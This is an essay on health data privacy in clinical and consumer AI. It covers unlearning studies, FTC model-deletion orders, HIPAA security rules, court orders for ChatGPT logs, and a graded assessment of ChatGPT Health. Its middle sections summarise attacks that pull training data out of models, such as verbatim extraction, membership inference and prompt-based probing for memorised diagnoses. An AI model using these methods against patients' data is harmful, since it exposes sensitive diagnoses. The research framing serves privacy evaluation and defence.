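In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records in clinical artificial intelligence*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to test six approximate methods, including one of their own, for removing records from a trained model. One of their models predicts from blood tests and vital signs whether an emergency patient has Covid-19. They trained it on patients in Oxford, removed some of the training records, and tested its diagnoses on later patients there. Before the removal, the model scored 0.880 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

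| Records removed | Attack score, retrained model | Attack score, approximate methods | Diagnostic score, retrained model | Diagnostic score, approximate methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.876 | 0.869–0.879 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.876 | 0.816–0.872 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.875 | 0.799–0.862 |

After removing 1% of the records, the approximate methods kept the model accurate but left clear traces of the deleted data. After removing 10%, they left almost no traces but made the model's diagnoses worse. The 1% result matters more in practice because deletion requests usually come from a few individuals. Attackers did less well on some American intensive-care data, where the best method's score after a 1% deletion was 0.59.

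Unlearning can also harm the patients whose records remain. Chen and colleagues found that the five existing methods commonly widened performance gaps between ethnic groups or hospitals. Their own method usually narrowed them, but its attack score in the Oxford test was still 0.75 after a 1% deletion. They consider retraining impractical for hospitals that receive many requests. Their argument is convincing for large models but less so for the one they tested, a small network that a hospital could probably retrain quickly on ordinary equipment.

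*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) tested four approximate methods of removing patients' data from a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 8,820 published, de-identified patient notes and on questions about them. When the patients were chosen at random, two methods had little effect. With a third, the model "forgot" the patients by repeating meaningless text, and the fourth had the same result once it had to remove 20% of them. Even when a model stopped answering the questions it had trained on, new questions could bring out the same facts. A company that tested its model only with the wording in a patient's complaint could therefore conclude too early that it had deleted her data.

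When all the patients removed had cancer, two methods also lowered the model's score on the remaining cancer patients, from about 0.83 when 5% of the dataset's patients were removed to 0.37 when 25% were. Its score on patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. Davoudi and colleagues warn that mass deletion could therefore worsen care for people who never asked to have their data deleted. But their questions were designed to require details from one patient's note, so the score mostly measures how well the model remembers individual patients, which a good medical model does not need to do. The study does not show how much general medical knowledge was lost, and it tested only one fairly small model.

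### Orders to delete models

American regulators have avoided these technical problems by ordering companies to delete whole models. In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The order closest to health care came in 2022 against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected children's data, including their weight and what they ate, without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models or algorithms built with them.

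Deleting a model eliminates everyone's data in it and takes away the company's profit from breaking the rules. But a patient cannot obtain a deletion order herself, and the FTC can obtain one only if the law has been violated. If a hospital lawfully de-identified her records and sold them to a developer, there may be no violation. Other parties may also hold copies of the model. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, required the company to tell outside parties to delete their models as well. Getting copies deleted is much harder once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

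### Reliable for their intended use

The fifth principle requires that data be reliable "for their intended use." The FTC's four-part version and HIPAA's Privacy Rule have no equivalent requirement, though the GDPR similarly requires data to be accurate in relation to the purpose of the processing. The HEW committee's detailed rules required data to have enough "accuracy, completeness, timeliness, and pertinence" for decisions about a person to be accurate and fair. The committee expected this requirement to discourage organizations from collecting more data than they could handle properly.

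The same record can be reliable for one question and not for another. If the woman with kidney disease asks what creatinine is, the assistant does not need her record. If she asks whether her kidneys are getting worse, it needs earlier results, with dates and units, from every laboratory she has used. If she asks whether she can take ibuprofen, which can harm damaged kidneys, it needs a recent kidney test and a full list of her medicines, including any she buys without a prescription. An imported chart may well lack these. If so, the assistant should tell her what is missing and ask about it, and it should not give a confident answer if the gap could make the advice dangerous.

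Mistakes in medical records are common. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health organizations. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one of their doctors' notes, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The true rate could be higher or lower, because patients judged the mistakes themselves and only about a fifth of those invited replied. Some of the most serious mistakes concerned diagnoses, medicines and test results, which an AI assistant would probably use.

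Language models often repeat mistakes in the medical text they are given. Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short medical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. The six models they tested repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Real mistakes in charts are usually more plausible than a nonexistent test, so they may be harder to detect.

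Missing information also causes errors. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to nearly 1,300 people in Britain, some of whom could consult a language model. The models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases. Many had left out important details, but some also misunderstood or ignored good answers, so missing information explains only part of the gap.

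Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones probably do better. But even a very capable model cannot use a blood test result that is missing from the record. An assessor can test how an assistant handles missing or wrong data by asking it the same question about a complete record and about damaged copies. One copy might lack the latest potassium result, another give it in the wrong unit, and a third include a different patient's result. The assessor would then count how often the assistant detects the problem and how often its advice becomes unsafe.

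## Security, leakage from models and compelled disclosure

The fifth principle also requires an organization to "take precautions to prevent misuse of the data." Under the detailed rules in the HEW report, an organization had to take reasonable precautions against any threat it could anticipate, teach the rules to every employee who worked with the system, and log every access. Before it transferred identifiable data to another system, it had to specify how the recipient must protect the data and have good reason to expect the recipient to comply.

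The transfer rule had one exception, for people who specifically asked an organization to send their data elsewhere. The woman with kidney disease did this when she asked the hospital to send ten years of test results to a health assistant. Neither the 1973 code nor HIPAA would have required the hospital to check the assistant's security first. But the code would also have bound the company that received the results, which HIPAA normally does not.

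### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule, which HHS published in 2003, covers electronic health data held by the organizations that HIPAA binds. According to HHS, these organizations must keep the data confidential, protect them from improper alteration, and make them available to authorized people when needed. They must also guard against "reasonably anticipated" threats, a phrase very close to HEW's wording.

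The HIPAA Security Rule lets a hospital choose its own technology. The hospital first assesses the risks to its data, then chooses measures that are reasonable for its size, equipment, budget and risks. It must limit each employee's access to what the job requires, verify users' identities, record activity in its systems and plan for emergencies. Some of the more specific measures are "required" and others are "addressable". A hospital can leave out an addressable measure if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable and uses an equivalent where that makes sense. Encryption is addressable, so a hospital can lawfully store unencrypted charts if it can justify doing so.

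In January 2025 HHS published a proposed update, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. It would make nearly all the measures compulsory, including encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires something in addition to a password. According to the HHS fact sheet, organizations would also have to scan for weaknesses every six months, have testers try to break in once a year, and keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how data move through it.

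A 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, shows why HHS might want this. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, calls it the largest breach of protected health data in American history. The attackers used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication.

Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would do about AI. Frost Brown Todd's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance* says HHS would expect the inventory to include AI software that handles patient data or was trained on it. McGuireWoods says HHS asked for comments on AI but did not propose stronger protections for the data it uses. Both descriptions seem right. A hospital would have to list its AI tools and consider their risks, but the proposal contains no special test for whether a model leaks its training data.

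The proposed update to the Security Rule may never take effect. In December 2025, a coalition of more than 100 health organizations asked HHS to withdraw it, citing the cost of compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the planned date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long term action". The EHR Association, which represents companies that sell electronic record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. HHS recently completed a separate change to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which GAO reviewed in *Department of Health and Human Services* (December 2026). The Security Rule of 2003, as amended, remains in force.

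### Sixteen health chatbots

The Security Rule doesn't cover most consumer chatbots, so tests by outsiders are some of the best evidence about their security. Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, tested 16 Android apps that handle medical questions, mental health and fitness. They found the apps by searching Google's app store in February and March 2025. Two had more than 10 million installs each, and the least installed had just over 1,000.

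The researchers worked in three phases:

1. They read each app's list of permissions and compared its privacy policy with Google's requirements.
2. They used a program called MobSF to search the code for known weaknesses without running the app.
3. They ran the apps and recorded their network traffic. Three apps refused to run in the test environment, and seven of the other 13 crashed often.

| Finding | Apps, out of 16 |
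|---|---|
| At least one third-party tracker in the code | 15 |
| Can run on Android 7.0 or older, which has known security holes | 10 |
| A form of encryption open to "padding oracle" attacks | 5 |
| Settings that permit unencrypted connections | 4 |
| A database that anyone with the web address could open | 3 |

The open databases were the most serious problem because reading them took no skill. One contained chatbot prompts and responses, along with keys for connecting to other services. The researchers could not tell whether the conversations came from real users or from the developer's tests.

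Most of the other findings are weaknesses that an attacker might be able to use. In a padding oracle attack, for example, someone sends altered versions of an encrypted message and works out its contents from the error responses. This is possible only if the app or server reveals those errors. Two of the four apps that permitted unencrypted connections did so mainly for addresses that developers use in testing. When the researchers recorded the traffic, they found that the apps were encrypting it. Another setting could let an attacker inspect and alter web pages shown inside an app. The study's text gives the number of apps with this setting as seven (43.7%), but its table lists six.

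MobSF sometimes reports problems that do not exist, and the researchers checked only some of its results by hand. They also withheld the apps' names for legal reasons, so users cannot tell whether their app was one of the three with an open database. Four developers acknowledged the findings, but Wairimu and Iwaya did not check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

The study covers phone apps and the databases they connect to. It did not test the AI models behind the chatbots, which can leak data in a way that ordinary security tests would miss.

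### How a model can disclose its training data

A hospital can encrypt its charts and log every access but still leak patients' data through a model it trained on them. A model's parameters sometimes encode particular training examples as well as general patterns, which is called memorization. Someone can then recover or recognize those examples from the model's output. The risk tends to be greater for larger models and for examples that appear many times in the training data.

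In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 verbatim passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model. They generated a large amount of text with the model and looked for passages to which it had assigned unusually high probability. Some of the recovered passages contained real people's names and contact details.

In a membership inference attack, which researchers also use to test unlearning, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model trained on it. Models often predict their training examples slightly better than similar examples they didn't train on, so the attacker can guess by checking how well the model predicts the record. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a developer trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

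### Six tests of a model trained on health records

Memorization is hard to measure in medicine because a good model should predict patients' diagnoses from general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tuberculosis. A model that suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough has learned a general medical pattern. But if it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old who has only high blood pressure and knee pain, because one such patient in the training data had the disease, it has disclosed that patient's diagnosis.

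They tested EHRMamba2, which continues patients' histories much as England's Foresight model does. Its input and output are codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, with markers for the time between them. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified dataset available to researchers, so the team could compare the model's output with the real records. They assumed an attacker who could enter prompts but not examine the model's parameters. The attacker's knowledge of the patient varied between tests, from nothing, to age alone, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

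| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared the model's continuation with the patient's real record | Closer when the attacker knew more codes; the best matches were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitivity | Removed a stigmatized diagnosis from the prompt and checked whether the model generated it | Never flagged from age alone; more often with longer prompts |
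| Probing | Trained a second program to find such diagnoses in the model's internal summary of a patient | Scores of 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Membership | Tried to tell patients in the training data from others | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and repeated the prompt | In the main examples, similar predictions at nearby ages |
| Subpopulation | Tested patients with rare codes and patients aged 85 or over | Two worrying rare diagnoses; no memorization found in the older group |

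In the sensitivity test, the stigmatized diagnoses were substance abuse, mental illness and infectious diseases such as HIV. The researchers generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if more than 30% of them contained the diagnosis. When they gave the model 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness. About 72% of them had such a diagnosis, compared with about 6% of all patients. But the researchers flagged only about 11% of the patients who had a mental illness diagnosis.

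A correct prediction in this test isn't necessarily a leak. One flagged patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV, so there was a medical basis for predicting HIV. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had made a short visit to the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for this patient, based on much weaker evidence.

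The perturbation test is meant to show whether a model has memorized a patient or learned a general pattern. The researchers change a personal detail, such as age, keep the medical history the same and run the prompt again. If the model still predicts hepatitis C for people a few years older or younger, it is probably relying on a general pattern. It has probably memorized one patient if the prediction disappears after a small change. To check that the test could detect memorization, the researchers built a toy model that always produced a rare digit after one opening sequence. When they changed the first digit of that opening, the rare digit appeared in about 2.5% of the sequences instead of 100%.

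The test is weaker on the real model because age was the only personal characteristic the test changed. If the model had memorized a patient from an unusual combination of two operations, changing the patient's age might make little difference, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the prediction reflected a general pattern. Comparing the flagged patients with similar patients who were not in the training data would be a useful further check.

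The two worrying results for rare diagnoses are also hard to interpret. The researchers gave the model a patient's age and a diagnosis that appeared only once in the training data, then checked whether it generated a sensitive condition. In these two cases the diagnoses in the prompt were sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, so anyone who could write the prompt already knew that the patient had a substance or mental health problem.

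Overall, the study found little sign that this model had memorized individual patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe their tests as a starting point, and the result is for a single model. The result might differ for a larger model or for an attacker who could examine the parameters.

### Why removing names is not enough

EHRMamba2 could not have disclosed a patient's name, because the de-identified records it trained on contained none, but an attacker in these tests does not need one. A former husband, for example, would already know whose record he was looking for, and might know his ex-wife's age, her operations and most of her prescriptions. If he entered these and the model had memorized her record, it could output a diagnosis she never told him about.

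De-identification makes it harder to identify the person a record belongs to. It offers much less protection against an attacker who already knows part of a particular person's record and is looking for the rest. People with rare diseases are at particular risk because a few medical codes may match nobody else.

A prediction can also harm someone whose records were not in the model's training data. If 50 codes are enough to predict mental illness fairly well, an insurer could use the model on an applicant from another country. Neither de-identification nor a perfect score on a memorization test would protect her. The 1973 principles would at least let her see and contest the prediction if the insurer kept it on file.

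### Differential privacy

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation reveals. It applies to procedures that include some randomness, such as a suitably modified form of training. Call the procedure M, and take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

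P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here P means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. If ε is small, any given result is almost as likely with the person's data as without it, so nobody can learn much about whether the person was included. If ε is large, the two probabilities can differ greatly.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a job applicant's record was in the data an addiction clinic used to train a model.

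1. The employer's initial odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101.
2. The employer studies the finished model. Whatever it finds, the evidence can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.
3. If ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.0101 × 2.718, or about 0.0275. That is a probability of 0.0275 / 1.0275, or about 2.7%.
4. If ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the odds can rise to at most about 30.1. That is a probability of 30.1 / 31.1, or about 97%.

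At ε = 1 the employer remains almost as uncertain as before, but at ε = 8 the guarantee would allow the employer to become nearly certain. These are upper limits on what the employer could learn, and a real attacker would usually learn much less. Still, a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε tells its users very little about how well their data is protected.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each step, they calculate how each example would change the model's parameters, cap the size of that change, add the changes together and add random noise to the total. The cap prevents one unusual patient from having a large effect on the model, and the noise hides the smaller effect that remains.

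Models trained this way usually carry a looser guarantee, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The extra term δ (delta) allows a small probability of results that break the stricter limit, so the 2.7% in the example is no longer a strict maximum. Developers need to keep δ far below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that picked one of 100,000 patients at random and published that patient's whole chart would still satisfy this definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000.

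An assessor also needs to know whether the guarantee protects a person or a single record. If a patient has ten scans in the training data and the developer protects each scan at ε = 1, the strict definition protects the patient only at ε = 10. In the employer example, the employer's belief could then rise above 99%.

The noise makes models less accurate, though in some recent medical models the loss has been small. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained models on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. The average diagnostic score fell from about 0.90 without differential privacy to about 0.87 at an ε of about 8, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The loss can be larger with hospital records. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) found that strong privacy sharply reduced the accuracy of predictions from intensive-care data, and that the private models learned disproportionately from large demographic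 groups. This is predictable, since the method is designed to limit what a model can learn from a few unusual people.

Those X-ray models lost about three points of accuracy for a guarantee that is weak in the worst case. Ziller and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that even a very large ε is worth having. In their experiments on medical images, it stopped attackers from reconstructing the training images and barely reduced accuracy. These results give developers a good reason to use some differential privacy, but a large ε still does not provide a strong guarantee, since someone may invent a better attack.

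### Federated learning and encryption

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the improved model. This avoids creating a single collection of records that thieves could steal or a company could reuse. But the parameter changes can reveal training data, and the finished model can still memorize patient data, as it could if the records had been pooled. Hospitals can reduce both risks by combining federated learning with differential privacy.

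Encryption protects data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transmission. But a chatbot company normally has to decrypt a user's question before its model can answer it, so encryption does not stop the company from training on the conversation or a dishonest employee with the right access from reading it. It also does not stop a court from ordering a company that holds the key to hand over the conversation.

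### When a court demands the data

The HEW committee's code required an organization to notify a person before handing over their data in response to a subpoena. The person could then object in court.

HIPAA has a weaker version of this rule. If a hospital receives a court order for a patient's chart, it can disclose what the order specifies without telling the patient. If it receives only a lawyer's subpoena, it generally needs evidence that someone has tried to notify the patient or has asked for a protective order, which restricts how the parties can use the chart. Federal certificates of confidentiality give some research data stronger protection. They largely prevent courts from obtaining identifiable data about participants, and the National Institutes of Health issues them automatically for the relevant studies it funds. Neither HIPAA nor these certificates cover ordinary conversations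 with a consumer chatbot.

A copyright case has shown that a court can stop a company from deleting those conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". A user who had deleted a conversation about a biopsy could no longer assume that OpenAI would erase it. One user asked to join the case to oppose the order, and Wang refused. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, so business customers again had better protection than the public.

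OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that autumn under a court-approved agreement, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). By then OpenAI and the publishers were arguing about how many existing logs the publishers could see. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the publishers first requested 120 million, and OpenAI persuaded them to accept 20 million. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

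Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations on November 7, 2025. She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025), and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). The judges accepted that conversations without copied articles were still relevant because they could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Stein thought users' privacy was safe enough because the sample was smaller than the original request, OpenAI would de-identify the conversations, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with them (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

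Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the people concerned. It puts their number at 20 million, but that is the number of conversations in the order, and one person may have had several. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI told Wang that courts do not let people suing Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". The comparison is reasonable, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in withholding evidence from its opponents.

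Whether the orders would have broken the 1973 rule depends on how well OpenAI removed identifying details. The rule covers only data that could identify someone with reasonable certainty. Most of the 20 million conversations probably could not identify anyone, but a few in which people described their illnesses, jobs and relatives probably could, even without a name. HEW would have required OpenAI to notify those users before releasing their conversations. OpenAI could have messaged their accounts, provided it had not yet cut the link between the accounts and the conversations.

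The practical danger to these users seems fairly small. The publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and the court has restricted what they can do with the logs. The New Jersey prosecutor who subpoenaed research files in 1969, by contrast, was looking for welfare fraud by particular families. A prosecutor or a divorcing spouse might well want one named person's conversations, and de-identified copies would be useless for that. In criminal investigations, American courts can also temporarily forbid a company to tell a user about the government's demand.

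On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the order covers 88 million logs, all from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

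## One consumer health assistant assessed

ChatGPT Health lets OpenAI's chatbot read a person's medical records and answer questions about them. OpenAI opened it to a small group in January 2026 and to American adults in July. The company has published enough about the product for an outsider to score it against the 1973 principles, but it changed the terms several times during the year. This assessment therefore covers the American consumer version as of November 19, 2026, when OpenAI updated its health privacy notice. It uses a help page from early November for details missing from the notice. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI offers to hospitals and insurers, is a separate product with different terms.

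### From the hospital to the conversation

Suppose the woman with kidney disease uses ChatGPT Health to understand her ten years of test results.

1. She opens the Health tab, finds her hospital and signs in to its patient portal. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, she can also connect Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. Android users can connect Health Connect, Google's equivalent of Apple Health.
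2. An intermediary fetches the hospital records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the January announcement, names b.well, and b.well (2026) calls itself the "underlying health data connectivity infrastructure" for the product.
3. OpenAI stores a copy that she can browse. She reviews a list of her conditions, medicines and family history, which becomes her Health profile.
4. She asks a question in any ChatGPT conversation, and ChatGPT draws on the records it finds relevant. The answer stays in her chat history, along with any results it quotes, until she deletes the conversation.
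5. If she has memory switched on, the conversation can also create memories. OpenAI says that it does not create them directly from the synced records.

ChatGPT can also send her updates she did not ask for, for example when a new record arrives.

To remove everything, she has to disconnect the hospital, delete the conversations that quote her results, and delete any memories that came from them. OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days after she disconnects.

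### The case for connecting records

OpenAI argues that people already ask ChatGPT about their health and get more useful answers when it knows their history. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask it health questions each week, up from the 230 million it reported in January. Their health information is often scattered across hospital portals, apps and watches. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, recounts that ChatGPT once used the medical history of Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, to warn her of a drug risk.

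One story from an executive doesn't show how often such warnings are right, but the reasoning behind the warning is sound. The woman with kidney disease might ask about ibuprofen without mentioning her latest kidney test, and an assistant that can read her records doesn't need her to mention it. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites a research paper that treats access to medical history as a safety requirement, because advice that ignores someone's medicines or allergies can hurt them.

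Doctors accept part of this case. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* reports that in the AMA's 2026 survey, 68% of physicians were comfortable with patients using AI for questions about medicines and 64% for general health questions. But 49% opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results, and 46% opposed it for radiology. An imported chart may well contain both kinds of results, and since September users have been able to select a synced record and get an explanation without typing a question.

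### How the terms changed in 2026

| | January | July | After the September and November updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | A small group from a waiting list | US adults, on the web and iPhone | Android users as well |
| Where ChatGPT used the records | Only in a separate Health space | In any conversation, after asking permission | In any conversation, normally without asking if the connection is new |
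| Training on conversations that use the records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |
| Advertising | No ads in Health | No ad targeting with the records or with conversations that use them | No ad targeting with the records; the notice does not mention the conversations |
| Intermediary named | b.well | None | None |

In January OpenAI presented separation as one of the main protections: Health had its own conversations, files and memories, none of which carried over into ordinary chats. OpenAI ended this separation in July after finding that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space. That was a reasonable ground for a redesign, since the separate space did not protect conversations held elsewhere. The drawback is that a diagnosis can now affect an answer about restaurants.

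At first, ChatGPT asked before it used someone's records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 14 describe a different default for new connections. Under the new default, ChatGPT uses the records whenever they seem relevant and asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already turned the prompts off, but people who prefer to be asked must now find the setting.

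The November change matters most. In July OpenAI had promised not to train on conversations that use connected records, "regardless of the model-training setting" a person chose. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) limits the promise to the synced data. Conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from them, "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". The relevant setting is on by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026).

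OpenAI's remaining promise therefore covers the stored copy of a test result but not the same result once ChatGPT has quoted it. If the woman asks whether her kidneys are getting worse, a good answer will contain several years of creatinine readings, and OpenAI may train on that answer. The September change makes this more likely to happen without her noticing, because ChatGPT can now bring her records into conversations where she did not ask for them. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, hide selected conversations behind a PIN but do not change the training setting.

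The notice does not state whether OpenAI may now train on conversations people had under the July promise. Doing so would be legally risky. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, partly for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of important changes to the notice, by email or otherwise, so some people could have missed this change.

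### Scores against the 1973 principles

The fifth principle gets two questions, one on reliability and one on misuse.

| 1973 principle | Question | Evidence | Grade | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Can users learn of every place that holds their data? | A public notice covers the data, the purposes and some kinds of vendor, but not the company that fetches hospital records | Stated | Partly met |
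| A way to find out contents and uses | Can a user see everything about her, and who has used it? | She can browse her records and export her data; OpenAI offers no list of recipients or of staff who opened them | Stated | Partly met |
| No new purpose without consent | Does OpenAI leave health conversations out of training unless the user agrees? | No; it may train on them unless she has turned the setting off | Stated, plus a few users' reports | Not met |
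| A way to correct records | Does a correction reach every copy? | She can edit her Health profile but not the hospital's records | Stated | Partly met |
| Reliable data | Are the imported data good enough for the answers ChatGPT gives? | OpenAI warns of gaps and has tested the quality of answers | Stated | Unknown |
| Precautions against misuse | Do the safeguards work? | OpenAI describes encryption and its own attack tests | Stated | Unknown |

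**Secrecy.** A lenient assessor could mark this principle "met" because the product is not secret, but the notice does not clearly cover b.well, the intermediary that collects records from hospitals. The notice lists hospitals, Apple Health and Health Connect as sources, and gives cloud hosts and customer service firms as examples of vendors. b.well fits neither list well. In an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI named b.well and said that disconnecting medical records would delete them there too. In the newer page, OpenAI promises deletion only from "OpenAI's systems". b.well may still delete its copy, but users can no longer learn this from OpenAI's main documents about the product.

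**Access.** The Health tab shows synced records and past conversations, and OpenAI says that requests made through its privacy portal include data used in Health. It doesn't say whether an export contains ChatGPT's conclusions about a user. A tester could find out by mentioning an invented allergy in one conversation, waiting for ChatGPT to save it as a memory, then looking for it in the export. The test wouldn't show which OpenAI employees or contractors had read the conversation. The HEW committee wanted a log of every access so that people could find out who had seen their data.

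**New purposes.** People connect their records to get explanations. The HEW committee's test was what the individual reasonably understood, and people who joined in August were explicitly promised that OpenAI would not train on these conversations. The principle is clearly not met for them. OpenAI has a better argument about people who joined after November 19, because the notice then disclosed the training. But a setting that was on by default in a general settings menu is weak evidence that anyone agreed to the training for medical records.

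The switch is the only part of this assessment with observed evidence, and that evidence is poor. The AI Downside describes a September discussion thread in which some users reported that the setting had come back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Nobody in the thread had run a controlled test. An assessor could run one with a few accounts by turning the setting off and checking it after each update.

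State law may be stricter than OpenAI's default. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information may be "Consumer Health Data" under Washington's My Health My Data Act. ChatGPT can explain a blood test without training on the conversation, so the training probably requires consent under that law, which defines consent as a clear affirmative act. OpenAI might therefore need Washington users to opt in, but the notice describes no separate default for them.

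**Correction.** If a user's hospital chart wrongly lists diabetes, she can mark the condition as no longer current in her Health profile or ask ChatGPT to do it. ChatGPT then confirms the change. This is more convenient than HIPAA's written procedure, but "no longer current" suggests she once had diabetes, and the hospital's entry remains. OpenAI's documents don't explain which version ChatGPT follows when the two conflict. They also don't describe a way to correct a single wrong laboratory result, although she can point out the mistake when she asks about that result.

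**Reliability.** OpenAI says that Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which lowers the standard that "intended use" implies. But it promotes the product as a way to follow changes in test results and to weigh options a doctor has discussed, and some users will act on what it tells them. OpenAI has worked with hundreds of physicians to write test cases, and reports that each of its GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5 on a demanding set of them. Those tests measure the answers, not how often the import drops a unit or leaves out a laboratory, or how ChatGPT responds when it does. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after someone stops taking it, and tells users to check important details against the original.

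**Misuse.** OpenAI encrypts all conversations and gives connected records additional encryption. It also runs checks before ChatGPT discloses health information through another connected app, and has its own testers try to defeat these checks. These precautions are sensible, but the right mark is "unknown" because no outside body has published a verification of them, and because the notice allows OpenAI to disclose data when the law requires it, as when a court ordered it to hand over logs in the copyright case.

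### The same evidence under other versions

An assessor who used the FTC's four-part version or the OECD guidelines would read the same documents and reach different conclusions.

| Subject | 1973 report | Four-part version | OECD guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about the system | Partly met | Partly met (notice) | Met (openness) |
| Seeing the data | Partly met | Met (access) | Partly met (individual participation) |
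| Correcting the data | Partly met | Met (access) | Partly met (individual participation) |
| New uses, such as training | Not met | Met (choice) | Partly met (purpose specification, use limitation) |
| Reliable data | Unknown | No such rule | Unknown (data quality) |
| Security | Unknown | Unknown (security) | Unknown (security safeguards) |
| Limits on collection | No such rule | No such rule | Partly met (collection limitation) |
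| Accountability | In the detailed rules only | No such rule | Partly met (accountability) |

The judgement on training changes most, because the same sentence in the privacy notice can be rated "not met", "partly met" or "met", depending on the version of the principles. The four-part version requires only that people can refuse, and they can. The OECD guidelines require the purpose to be stated by the time the data is collected, which OpenAI did for people who joined after November 19. For earlier users, training must be "not incompatible" with explaining their results. OpenAI says the training will make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which is at least a plausible argument for compatibility.

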